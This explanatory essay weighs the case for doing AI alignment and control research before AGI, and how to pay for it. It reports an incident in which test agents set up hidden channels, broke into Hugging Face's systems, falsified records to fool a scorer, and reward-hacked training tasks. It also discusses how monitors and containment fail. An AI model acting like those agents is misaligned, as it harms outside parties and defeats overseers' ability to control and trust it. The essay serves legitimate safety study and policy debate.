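# Prioritising AI alignment and control research before artificial general intelligence, and how to fund it

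## What alignment and control research is, and the problems it names

AI alignment research is the study of how to make an artificial intelligence (AI) system pursue the goals and follow the limits that its developers intend. AI control research is the study of how to keep a system from causing serious harm, even if its goals differ from the intended ones, by monitoring it, restricting what it can access and containing it. Capability research is work to make AI systems able to do more. Most of the debate about how to divide effort among the three concerns frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time.

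The Alignment Project, a research fund of over £15 million whose backers include the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic, distinguishes control from alignment by the questions researchers ask. Control researchers ask how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when the systems attempt them, while alignment researchers ask how to design systems that do not attempt them. The two approaches protect against the same harm and can be used together, much as most shops both hire honest cashiers and count the till every night.

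Researchers disagree about whose intentions should count. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that about 83% of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics. Safety researchers tend to trace failures to a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers ask whose values and interests the objective serves. The definition of alignment given above comes from the safety side, and it counts a system as aligned even if it faithfully carries out the wishes of a reckless developer.

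### Artificial general intelligence and weak superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work about as well as skilled people, but definitions vary in how much work and how much skill they require. On a scale that Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023, "exceptional" AGI must match or exceed the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. A system could meet a looser definition well before it met that one, so a claim that AGI is near or has arrived means little without a stated definition.

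The distinction behind the term "weak superintelligence" dates from *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), in which the mathematician Vernor Vinge argued that confining superhuman machines was impractical. The engineer Eric Drexler had suggested that people could keep such machines within rules or physical barriers and use their results safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, he argued, the prisoner would surely come up with advice that happened to lead to release. Vinge called human thought at very high speed "weak superhumanity". "Strong superhumanity" would involve more than speed. He suggested that a dog's mind run very fast for a thousand years might never reach a single human insight, and that a strongly superhuman mind might be as far from ours as ours is from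 the dog's.

Later writers kept the terms but drew the line between them differently. An *FAQ* on superintelligence in the archive of the Extropians mailing list used "weak superintelligence" in Vinge's sense, a human-like mind running at a faster clock speed. According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 5*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book distinguishes speed superintelligence from a collective form, made up of many smaller intellects, and a quality form, which can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice. The companion guide *Superintelligence 6* places his "strong superintelligence" beyond the point where one AI system is as capable as all of human civilisation.

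In the debate over research priorities, the phrase is used more loosely, for AI that outperforms the best people in many fields but that people, with tools, can still partly check and contain. No standards body or textbook defines it. This use differs considerably from Vinge's in 1993. He introduced the weak form as an example of something that nobody could keep locked up, whereas AI now counts as weak because people can still partly contain it.

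The period matters to researchers because its systems are strong enough to show the problems and may still be weak enough to study. Testing a model that cannot find software flaws does not show whether a better model would exploit one without permission. With a model far more capable than its overseers, the experiment itself might be dangerous, or nobody might be able to interpret the results. *IIIc. Superalignment*, from the essay Situational Awareness by a former member of OpenAI's alignment staff, gives a reason to worry about leaving the research late, arguing that the techniques that steer current models will not scale to superhuman ones.

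*Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* objects that experiments on weaker systems might not reveal every problem in advance. A sufficiently capable system whose aims differ from ours might be able to tell a simulated world from the real one, and would then have no reason to misbehave where researchers could see it.

### Control in practice, and the Hugging Face incident

Control generally relies on monitoring, restricted access and the ability to stop a system. Monitoring means that people, or other AI models they use, check what a system does and raise an alarm when something looks wrong. Restricted access means that a system gets only the files, connections and permissions its task requires. Stopping a system requires a technical switch and a person with the authority and willingness to use it. Because any single safeguard can fail, engineers try to build safeguards that overlap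 but are independent of one another.

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows how alignment and control can fail together. The company was measuring the hacking skill of several models, chiefly an internal research model that it did not intend to release. The test, ExploitGym, asked each AI agent (a model that works through a task in many steps, using software tools) to exploit a weakness in a given program and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed among themselves came from that group. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but the agents found a way to exchange messages and reach the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the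 systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, investigated at OpenAI's request with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR's investigators concluded that the main purpose was to learn how the automated scorer worked, while OpenAI gives more weight to a search for ready-made solutions.

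The alignment failure was that the agents went beyond their task and attacked an outside company, which nobody had asked them to do. Some wrote in their reasoning that the attack was arguably unauthorised and then carried on, although a few others declined to join. The control failure was that OpenAI ran its tests without the safeguards that cover its public products and without the monitors that read a model's reasoning. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in, but this estimate benefits from hindsight because OpenAI improved the monitors knowing what had happened. Staff also had earlier chances to act. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that a team noticed the messages and forbidden internet access in late May, and that in June responders advised that there was no need to stop a test run in which agents were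 already misusing shared systems. METR did not set out to verify OpenAI's account of its response.

### The problems

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gave the field its first widely used list of problems. Roytburg and Miller credit it with turning philosophical concerns into a technical agenda of five problems: negative side effects, reward hacking, scalable oversight, safe exploration and robustness to distributional shift (a difference between the conditions of training and use). A more recent list in *Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025) keeps most of these and adds deception, the difficulty of understanding models' internal workings and the lack of formal proofs of safety, though the problems overlap.

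Most accounts begin with misspecified goals because the mechanism is simple. Developers seldom write a goal into a model directly. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and changes so that the rewarded actions become more likely. The reward stands in for the goal, but the system can earn it in ways the developers did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking. About a decade ago, OpenAI trained an agent on a boat-racing game, and the agent learned to earn reward by collecting the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the course.

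Hacks by current models can be much more elaborate. In a training run that OpenAI reviewed after the July incident, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It reached the original through a flaw in the test set-up and copied it. The copy earned a reward, so training reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the hacks it has seen. It also concedes that the line between a hack and a legitimate solution is hard to draw, because users sometimes want an agent to take a clever shortcut.

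None of this requires an AI to be hostile. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis of the attack, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). His company still suffered a serious intrusion, which may be the more useful fact for anyone planning safeguards.

Goals can also generalise wrongly. The reward may be sound in the situations that training covers, but the system may still carry a somewhat different lesson into other situations. OpenAI trains its models to divide up work with other agents through an official collaboration tool. In rare cases during training, agents without that tool improvised their own channels, often after one agent found a note that another had left for itself. OpenAI believes that this habit grew out of the multi-agent training. Over one run, the total rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but the more serious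 kind, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. Training later reinforced some of the improvised exchanges, so wrong generalisation and faulty reward both contributed to the behaviour. A developer who sees only the behaviour may have trouble telling which problem to fix.

Cases like this also show why alignment and capability research overlap more than their definitions suggest. Developers want models that collaborate and persist, since a model that gives up at the first obstacle is of little use for hard problems. Yet OpenAI found that the longer an agent could reason about an ExploitGym task, the more likely it was to probe the limits of its environment and join the other agents. To counter this, the company rewards agents for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It is hard to say whether that makes a model less capable or better at its job.

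Training of this kind requires someone who can judge the work. Scalable oversight is the problem of how people can judge AI work that is too long or too difficult for them to check unaided. The July investigation is an example. METR's team had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Three people with six days on OpenAI's premises could not read all of it, so they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The investigation used an estimated $400,000 in computing credits. The team also knew what it was looking for, while people doing routine supervision may not.

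A person with enough time can read a long transcript but may still be unable to tell whether an advanced proof or a large program is right. OpenAI's *The research problem* proposed a stand-in for supervising work beyond human judgement that anyone can study now. A small model supervises a larger one, as people would supervise a superhuman system, and the experimenters check whether the larger model learns to do the hard tasks correctly or merely copies its supervisor's mistakes. How well any form of oversight will keep pace as models improve remains an open question.

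Oversight becomes even harder if the system works against it. A system is deceptive in the technical sense used here if it produces false evidence about what it has done, and the term assumes nothing about machine minds. The ExploitGym agents had worked out the hidden data early on, but they wrongly expected the scorer to check whether they had obtained it in the intended way, so they looked for ways to alter the record of their own actions. METR's team found small-scale falsification in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors finally see, and that it found little sign of attempts to mislead human reviewers.

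The reasoning behind it should concern evaluators. OpenAI calls it metagaming, in which a model reasons explicitly about how its training or evaluation works in order to get a higher reward. The model's behaviour in a test then depends partly on what it believes the test is, so good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. In this case, though, the model behaved worse because it believed a strict examiner was watching.

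Investigators could establish most of this because the models wrote it down. A chain of thought is the text a model produces while it works towards an answer, and OpenAI found the attempts at deception highly explicit there. This text is much easier to read than the model's internal computation, which consists of enormous numbers of learned numerical values. Even so, METR's team, specialists with unredacted transcripts and access to OpenAI's staff, says it could not always tell what a passage meant. For a time its members thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' joint projects, and they learned only on their third visit that one of the agents had given itself that name.

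Interpretability research tries to look beyond the text a model produces by identifying what the numerical values inside the model represent and, sometimes, changing them to alter its behaviour. *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* points out that engineers can already read and overwrite every one of these values, but that this does not let them decide what the model thinks about.

### Whether control is a stopgap

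Many in the field regard control as something to rely on while alignment remains unsolved. The Alignment Project says that alignment methods cannot yet ensure that more capable systems will act safely, so control researchers develop practical ways to prevent catastrophe in the meantime. On this view, control would have a much smaller role if alignment were solved.

A harsher version of the view holds that control research addresses the wrong risk. *The Case Against AI Control Research* argues that most of the danger comes from superintelligence rather than early transformative AGI, because superintelligence would kill or permanently disempower humanity unless people solve certain technical alignment problems before building it. Control research mainly addresses deliberate scheming by the early systems and is not meant to work on stronger ones, so it would address only a small share of the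 total risk even if it succeeded. Vinge had reached a similar conclusion about containment three decades earlier. He added that rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would also make it clearly less able than an unrestricted one, and that human competition would favour the more dangerous design.

Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, argue that controllability should rank equally with alignment. They define a controllable system as one that explicit signals can reliably interrupt, override, redirect and constrain while it runs, and that loses no ordinary usefulness when no such signal is present. They consider alignment necessary but insufficient. Training can give a model a preference for safe behaviour, but other considerations can outweigh that preference in the middle of a long task, and they should not be able to outweigh an order to stop. They want designers to build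 in authority, the means to interrupt and enforce, restrictions that persist over many steps, and records that outsiders can inspect, because a developer's commitment to alignment, however sincere, provides none of these.

Perrier goes further and would bring alignment itself under control theory, the branch of mathematics that engineers use to keep aircraft and power grids stable. "Control" here has its engineering sense, the adjustment of a system towards a target by feedback, which is broader than the containment of a possibly hostile AI. In one of Perrier's toy models, the parameters *w* of an AI model change at each training step by an update *u* that the engineer chooses, plus some noise ξ:

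*w*(t+1) = *w*(t) − *u*(t) + ξ(t)

A measure of the model's behaviour, *y*, is a weighted sum of those parameters with noise *v* of its own:

*y*(t) = *c*·*w*(t) + *v*(t)

The engineer chooses updates that keep *y* close to a target, such as a limit on toxic output. For equations this simple, standard methods give the best sequence of updates. The difficulty is finding *c*, which measures how much each parameter contributes to the behaviour. Perrier treats *c* as known in the example, but nobody has anything like it for a frontier model, which is the problem of opaque reasoning expressed mathematically. Perrier acknowledges that the equations are a simplified stand-in, and argues that control theory at least helps engineers estimate how uncertain their control is.

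The Hugging Face incident gives some support to those who want alignment and control ranked equally, though less than it first appears to. After the incident, OpenAI slowed some of its training and measured how often a model compromised outside systems during the same kind of test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the standing instructions and surrounding software of the company's public product. That is a large effect for measures that already existed, but the figure is preliminary and comes from OpenAI itself. Part of the effect may also come from the instructions, which work only if the model follows them, and to that extent the result reflects alignment as much as control. Isolation from the internet, the barrier that depended least on the model's cooperation, failed during the incident.

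Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides have different machines in mind. Li and colleagues write about agents already in use, which people can interrupt if someone builds the means and staff are willing to use it. *The Case Against AI Control Research* is about systems that no one has built, for which there is no comparable evidence. The value of control then depends a good deal on how long the period of weak superintelligence lasts. If it lasts several years, safeguards could prevent a great deal of harm, and researchers would have time to learn from the failures. A method that works only on the weaker systems will gain very little time if that period is over in a few months.

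## The case for putting this research first

Much of the case for putting alignment and control research first rests on the worry that a period of weak superintelligence could be short, leaving little time for research that had not already begun. Proponents also argue that some failures would be irreversible, that capability is advancing faster than our ability to direct it, and that markets spend too little on safety. They add that some of the research takes years, and that more spending later could not make up for lost time. They conclude that this work should run ahead of capability research, or at least keep pace with it, and that researchers should do most of it before AGI arrives.

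### Irreversible harm

Engineers usually learn about safety from accidents. After an aircraft crashes, investigators find the fault and engineers change the next design. This works only if survivors can still make changes, and advocates of early research doubt that they could after losing control of a very capable AI system. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the standard method of training models on human feedback, now sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

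In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of human extinction at no less than 10%, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Both men appear in a series of interviews with current and former employees of AI companies, and its makers concede that their sample is not representative. Nobody can check such estimates, but the case for putting this research first does not depend on a high one. It depends on whether people could recover from a failure.

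High estimates may even be a poor foundation for it. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that pessimism about existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a permanent ruin of humanity's prospects) tends to weaken the case for reducing that risk. A very simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose humanity runs the same risk of extinction *r* in every century, and each century it survives is worth *v*. The expected value of the future is then

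*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

Cutting the risk in the present century alone by a fraction *f* raises this sum by exactly *f·v*, whatever the value of *r*. If the risk is higher, there is more to prevent now, but the future being saved is likely to be shorter, and in this model the two effects cancel. A pessimist who wants to rest the case on humanity's long future therefore has to add that the danger will fall sharply after some limited period. Many advocates of alignment research believe this, since a method that works on the first superhuman systems might keep later ones safe too, but it needs its own support. That claim matters much less to an argument that counts only people alive today, which is one way the economist Charles Jones has assessed how much spending the risk would justify.

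### Capability and the means of directing it

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) found that no existing technique gave quantitative guarantees about the safety of advanced general-purpose models. The Hugging Face break-in two years later suggests that developers still lacked such assurance in practice. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of racing to build systems they cannot fully control or understand, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

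It is harder to show that AI capability is advancing faster than people's ability to control it. Developers can compare successive models by their test scores or by the length of the tasks they complete, but there is no equivalent score for control, so the two rates cannot be compared directly. Advocates have better evidence for a narrower claim, that companies train and use systems before they have methods that could show those systems are safe. The narrower claim is enough to support early research, because a constant gap between capability and control is still dangerous if systems keep getting more capable.

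### Why markets may pay too little

Economists call something a public good when people can benefit from it without paying and one person's use leaves no less for others. A published method for keeping AI systems under control is close to a public good. Suppose developing the method costs $100 million and would spare each of five companies $40 million in expected losses. Together they would save $200 million, but a company that paid for it alone would end up $60 million worse off, so each has a reason to wait for another to pay. People outside the industry would benefit too, which widens the gap between the method's total value and its value to any one company.

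Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, applies this reasoning to frontier AI and finds that markets reward some kinds of safety. Customers notice when a chatbot invents facts, so a company that solved this problem would have a large advantage over its rivals. Companies have less reason to prevent rare catastrophes, because customers cannot see that a model has become slightly less likely to cause one, and many of the victims would never have bought anything from the company. Young companies that need fast revenue growth to keep their investors have even less reason to spend money on preventing an accident that may never happen.

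Exploratory research adds another difficulty because the company pays the whole cost at the start and its rivals can copy much of the result. Trout thinks much safety research is still exploratory. The articles that Trout treats as the start of AI control and dangerous-capability testing were only about two years old when Trout wrote. As evidence of neglect, Trout cites reports that leading companies rushed such tests or ran them after release, and OpenAI's decision to disband the team that worked on controlling superhuman systems.

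These examples make underinvestment plausible but do not measure it. Trout also works for a company that insures AI risks and recommends compulsory insurance for catastrophic ones, although the company did not fund the research. Rivals can copy capability research as well as safety research, so copying alone cannot explain why safety would lose out. The difference is that competition for customers pushes companies to spend heavily on capability despite the copying, but does not similarly push them to prevent rare disasters.

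### Research that money cannot hurry

Suppose that developing a method for checking a model's goals takes six steps of four months each, and that each step depends on the result of the one before. The project then takes two years. A company that hires more people can try several approaches to the same step at once, but it can't start the next step early. If the money arrives one year before AGI, the researchers will have finished only three steps when AGI arrives, even with twice the money.

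Most projects combine dependent steps with work that people can share out. If *S* is the time in months that the dependent steps take, *P* is the shareable work in person-months and *n* is the number of researchers, the project takes at least

*T* = *S* + *P*/*n*

With *S* = 24 and *P* = 120, ten researchers need 36 months and a hundred need a little over 25. Adding more researchers can't bring the total below 24 months. If each attempt at a step succeeds only three times in four, the dependent steps will take 32 months on average instead of 24.

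The four months are an assumption, and better tools might shorten them. If AI assistants halved the length of every step, the whole project would only just fit into the last year. How much a step can be shortened depends on the work involved. A training run or a long trial of a system in use may be hard to speed up, even if the analysis afterwards takes minutes.

In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed and a further 24.3% expected it within two years. If either group is right, a two-year project that starts now will finish too late. The sample is small, and the poll defined AGI fairly loosely, as a system that matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks.

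### Which premises carry the conclusion

The argument depends heavily on irreversibility. If people could recover from any failure, they could release systems and fix what went wrong, as they do with most technologies. The argument also depends on the gap between capability and control, because there is no need to hurry research that will be ready in time anyway. Even if both premises hold, a government could still wait until the last year and then spend enormous sums. That plan fails only for research whose steps depend on earlier ones, since those steps can't all be done at once.

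The public-good argument supports putting this research first but is not sufficient, because it would justify a subsidy at any time, before or after AGI. It does explain why companies left to themselves are unlikely to close the gap, and so why someone else may have to pay for the research or compel companies to. Even if a sceptic showed that companies already spend generously on safety, they would still have to show that the research will finish in time.

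### Differential technological development

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a more general form of the argument in a 2002 paper on existential risks. He proposed that societies should delay harmful technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the harmful ones, and called this "differential technological development". For example, he wanted defences against advanced nanotechnology in place before many independent powers could attack with it. He applied the idea to AI in *Superintelligence* (2014).

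Bostrom suspects that, unless science and technology effectively stop, people will eventually acquire every important capability that technology could provide. On that view, a permanent ban is unlikely to hold, but people may still be able to change which technology comes first. Toby Ord, another philosopher, supports the strategy for a similar reason in *The Precipice* (2020), arguing that people may be able to speed up protection against a risky technology even if preventing the technology is too difficult.

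The order can matter more than the dates because the danger depends on how long people have one technology without the other. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a dangerous kind of AI arrives in 2035, that reliable protection arrives in 2038, and that each unprotected year carries a 5% chance of catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe over the three years is

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

If both technologies arrive ten years later, there are still three unprotected years and the same 14% risk. Getting the protection three years earlier, without changing when the other technology arrives, removes that risk.

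The same reasoning applies to technologies that seem unrelated. Bostrom argued that a superintelligence that turned out well could help people manage the dangers of advanced nanotechnology. If nanotechnology came first, people would have to survive it without that help and then face superintelligence as well. Christiano added in 2014 that economic growth must eventually reach physical limits, so faster progress across the board will make little difference to the far future, but the order of discoveries might determine whether humanity survives that long.

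When a technology arrives still matters in some cases. Bostrom distinguishes risks that build up the longer the world stays in some condition, such as the yearly chance of an asteroid strike, from risks that come with a transition, such as the arrival of superintelligence. Delay increases the first kind and reduces the second only if people use the time to prepare. The strategy also assumes that someone can tell protective work from dangerous work in advance. This is easier with vaccines and viruses than with AI. For example, training on human feedback made models easier to direct but also much easier to sell.

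### When work is worth most

This leaves open which kinds of work to do first. Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), asks how the value of an hour's work depends on when somebody does it, and gives reasons for working earlier and reasons for working later.

The main reason to wait is what Ord calls nearsightedness. The further away a threat is, the less people know about what form it will take or how best to deal with it. Someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer may later learn that the danger came from something else, that regulation would have achieved more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the same work anyway. Ord thinks it quite plausible that specific research done early has less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

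Other kinds of work gain from an early start. One is what Ord calls course setting, which means finding out whether a field is heading in the right direction. A field wastes less if it corrects a mistake in its second year rather than its twentieth. Training and better organisation also bring benefits for longer if they come sooner. Growth can have the largest effect. Ord suggests that an hour spent persuading others to join might produce a hundred hours of work later. But a movement that grows too quickly may lose its values or collapse. Money and political influence also stay useful, because people can direct them at whatever the problem turns out to be.

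Ord lists the need for a long succession of steps as another reason to start early, but it is the factor he is "least certain of". He accepts that nobody should save all the research for the final year, but the examples he knows from business suggest a head start of a couple of years at most, and he cannot say how that compares with the effort wasted by working on the wrong problem. This weakens the case for early research, because its most careful analyst is least certain of the premise that rules out waiting. The two-year example above is at the upper end of his range. To justify starting ten years ahead, an advocate would need to point to research that requires a much longer succession of steps.

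In 2014, Ord advised spending the next decade mostly on setting direction, building skills and growing the movement, and leaving most of the specific research until later. He made exceptions for early technical work that could show whether a risk was credible, win academic respect for the field or keep a young movement from becoming too abstract to attract anyone. His advice also depended on forecasts from the time, which implied that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. That decade has now passed, and by Ord's reasoning specific research should be worth more than it was then, because researchers can study agents that actually deceive their graders instead of having to imagine them.

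There is still no agreed date to plan around. Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that nobody has enough evidence to say when AI will begin to transform the world, and that this uncertainty matters even more for a community's plans than for an individual's. Unlike a person, who has to choose one project, a field can support some projects that would help if AGI came next year and others that need ten years to produce results.

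### If nobody knows the design

One objection is that if nobody knows how AGI will work, research done now may not apply to it. In the Cybernews poll, 52.4% of respondents thought AGI required a fundamental breakthrough, 26.2% thought current methods might be enough, and 19.4% thought they were enough. The published figures do not show whether respondents expected a breakthrough to add to today's methods or replace them.

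The case for early research does not depend on predicting the design of AGI. Let *q* be the probability that research done now will apply to the AGI that people eventually build. Let *s* be the probability that the same research would finish in time if it began only once the design was known. If late research is certain to fit the design, starting now gives the better chance of success when *q* is greater than *s*. For the project with six dependent steps and one year left, *s* is close to zero, so even a small chance that the early work will apply is enough to favour starting now. For a task that a large team could finish in three months, *s* is close to one, so waiting is better.

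Anyone who argues for doing a particular piece of research before AGI therefore has to show that a late start would probably fail, and give a specific reason to expect the results to still apply if AI designs change. Arguing that AGI will be important doesn't establish either point. Research on monitoring agents through their actions may still apply, because any useful agent has to act. A detailed map of one model's internal values is less likely to, though the people who made it would bring their skills to the next model.

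The objection also assumes that safety researchers must wait to find out what the design will be. As Trout notes, many experts want to rethink how developers build powerful AI, so that systems are safe by design or come with formal proofs of their behaviour. If that research succeeded early enough, it could influence which design developers choose. It would probably require scientific breakthroughs, so it is the work that most needs an early start, though also the most likely to fail.

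### What AI researchers say

Surveys suggest that most AI researchers want more safety research. The largest series comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which has surveyed people who publish in leading AI conferences and journals four times since 2016. The latest results, from answers collected in December 2024, appeared in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that 72% of respondents supported more or much more AI safety research.

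For each survey, the table shows this share and the year by which respondents gave "high-level machine intelligence" a 50% chance of existing. The term means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, which is stricter than most definitions of AGI.

| Survey | Respondents | Wanted more priority for safety research | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
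| 2016 | 352 | 47% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 68% | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 70% | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 72% | 2042 |

AI Impacts asked researchers how much AI safety research should be prioritised, and one version of the question included work on biased AI among its examples of such research. Trout reports that the combined share answering "more" or "much more" hardly differed between versions, but fewer people chose "much more" when bias was among the examples. Trout infers that researchers regard catastrophic risks as especially neglected. This is possible, but a small shift between two strong answers is weak evidence for it.

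In a separate survey of machine-learning researchers, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), 68% said AI safety should be prioritized more than it was at the time. The survey defined safety broadly, including robustness and trustworthiness as well as following the operator's intentions. Both surveys asked for a comparison with the present, so if safety research grew between them, an unchanged majority for "more" would mean that the amount researchers wanted had also grown.

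AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for the 2024 survey and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%. It removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. Researchers who worry about AI may have been more likely to answer, although these numbers are not evidence that they were. Staff of frontier companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less than they used to. Grace defends the series in a methodological *FAQ*, where she writes that people underrate its robustness because of misunderstandings, which may be partly due to terse descriptions of the method.

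Answers can also depend heavily on how the question is framed. In the 2024 survey, the date for an even chance of automation was 2042 for every task but 2098 for every occupation. People this unsure about the future of their field may know a lot about building AI but still be unreliable guides to how much protection it needs.

Even a perfect survey would measure researchers' opinions, not how much research is needed. Respondents who chose "more" did not say how much more, so they may not support any particular figure, such as the third of AI research budgets that some researchers have proposed. The 72% also does not show that a majority favours alignment research in particular. In 2024, 46% of respondents expressed substantial or extreme concern about powerful AI with badly set goals, while 83% were that concerned about AI making false information easier to spread. In a different study of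 more than 4,000 AI researchers, which Portfolio also describes, 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words.

Respondents agreed far less about the speed of development. When asked which global pace would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose faster, 29% the current pace and 34% slower. If the same people answered both questions, at least 38% wanted more safety research without wanting slower progress.

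## The view that research cannot catch up unless development slows

If part of the research takes two years however many people work on it, and AGI is one year away, no amount of funding will be enough to finish it in time unless AGI is delayed. Two camps argue for delay but ask for different things. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, holds that nobody will solve alignment in time at any plausible level of funding, so governments must agree to halt development. Advocates of pacing hold that the research can succeed if developers improve their models more slowly. Since September 2026 these advocates have included the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic.

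### The case for a halt

MIRI worked on alignment for most of two decades. In January 2024 it announced that the field was extremely unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction, and it moved its main effort from research to policy and public communication. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, explained why in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

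People who hold this view point out that many different goals could lead a model to the same output during training. They expect a far more capable system to pursue goals nobody chose once it has options that training never offered. They think very few of those goals would leave room for people.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue against relying on more research mainly because of the limits of testing. Developers can test an alignment method only on systems too weak to overpower them, but they need it to work on a system that is strong enough to do so. If it fails there, nobody gets a second attempt. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with space probes, which engineers can't repair after launch and sometimes lose to small mistakes, even though the physics is well understood. Alignment researchers have no comparable theory. More money would therefore produce more proposals, but no way to find out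 which of them would work on the stronger system.

Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty that bans the training of more capable models and puts large collections of AI chips under international monitoring. They doubt that even a few more years would be enough for researchers to solve alignment, and suggest using a long halt to enhance human intelligence first.

The usual reply is that capability may grow gradually. Developers would then work with a series of slightly stronger systems and could correct a method several times before a failure became fatal. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that one system in the series must still be the first that could defeat humanity. Both points can be true, and the disagreement is about how closely the last safe system would resemble the first dangerous one. MIRI is confident that the two will differ in the ways that matter, but the evidence now available doesn't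 justify confidence either way.

### The case for pacing

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, used to think that slowing down was pointless. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that when people proposed a pause in 2023, nobody could say what researchers would do with the time. The models of that period could not act coherently as agents and were capable of little deception. He writes that studying their alignment was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and believes that if developers had an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and spent it on alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk.

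Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. One is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build the next generation of models, which he thinks has sped up progress sharply since the summer of 2026. The other is the attack on Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents, no worse aligned but more capable, could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

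The attack is also some of the best evidence that more time would help, since OpenAI used what it learned to improve its monitors. Advocates of pacing want developers to have many such rounds of failure and repair before models become much stronger. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* says Amodei would use the extra time for more careful day-to-day operation, alignment, interpretability and longer testing.

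### What the companies did in 2026

Amodei links the phrase "pacing the frontier" to an open letter of that name from July 2026. OpenAI was the first large company to slow down. Heath (2026) reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, that the company had paused frontier training and shifted resources towards safety. OpenAI later wrote in *Path to Astra* that it had stopped training aimed at deployment for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August.

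On 6 September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for voluntary slowdowns until companies had common safety standards, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). He accepted that defenders would need powerful AI, but said that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then told staff that he might seek a pause coordinated with rival companies. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, notes that rivals might be hard to persuade.

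Amodei's essay followed on 12 September. It proposed three steps:

1. Companies give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that outsiders can check whether a company keeps its promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

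Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month OpenAI paused again, this time stopping both training and evaluation of its most capable models. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI attributed the pause to safety and security work and said the competitive disadvantage was real.

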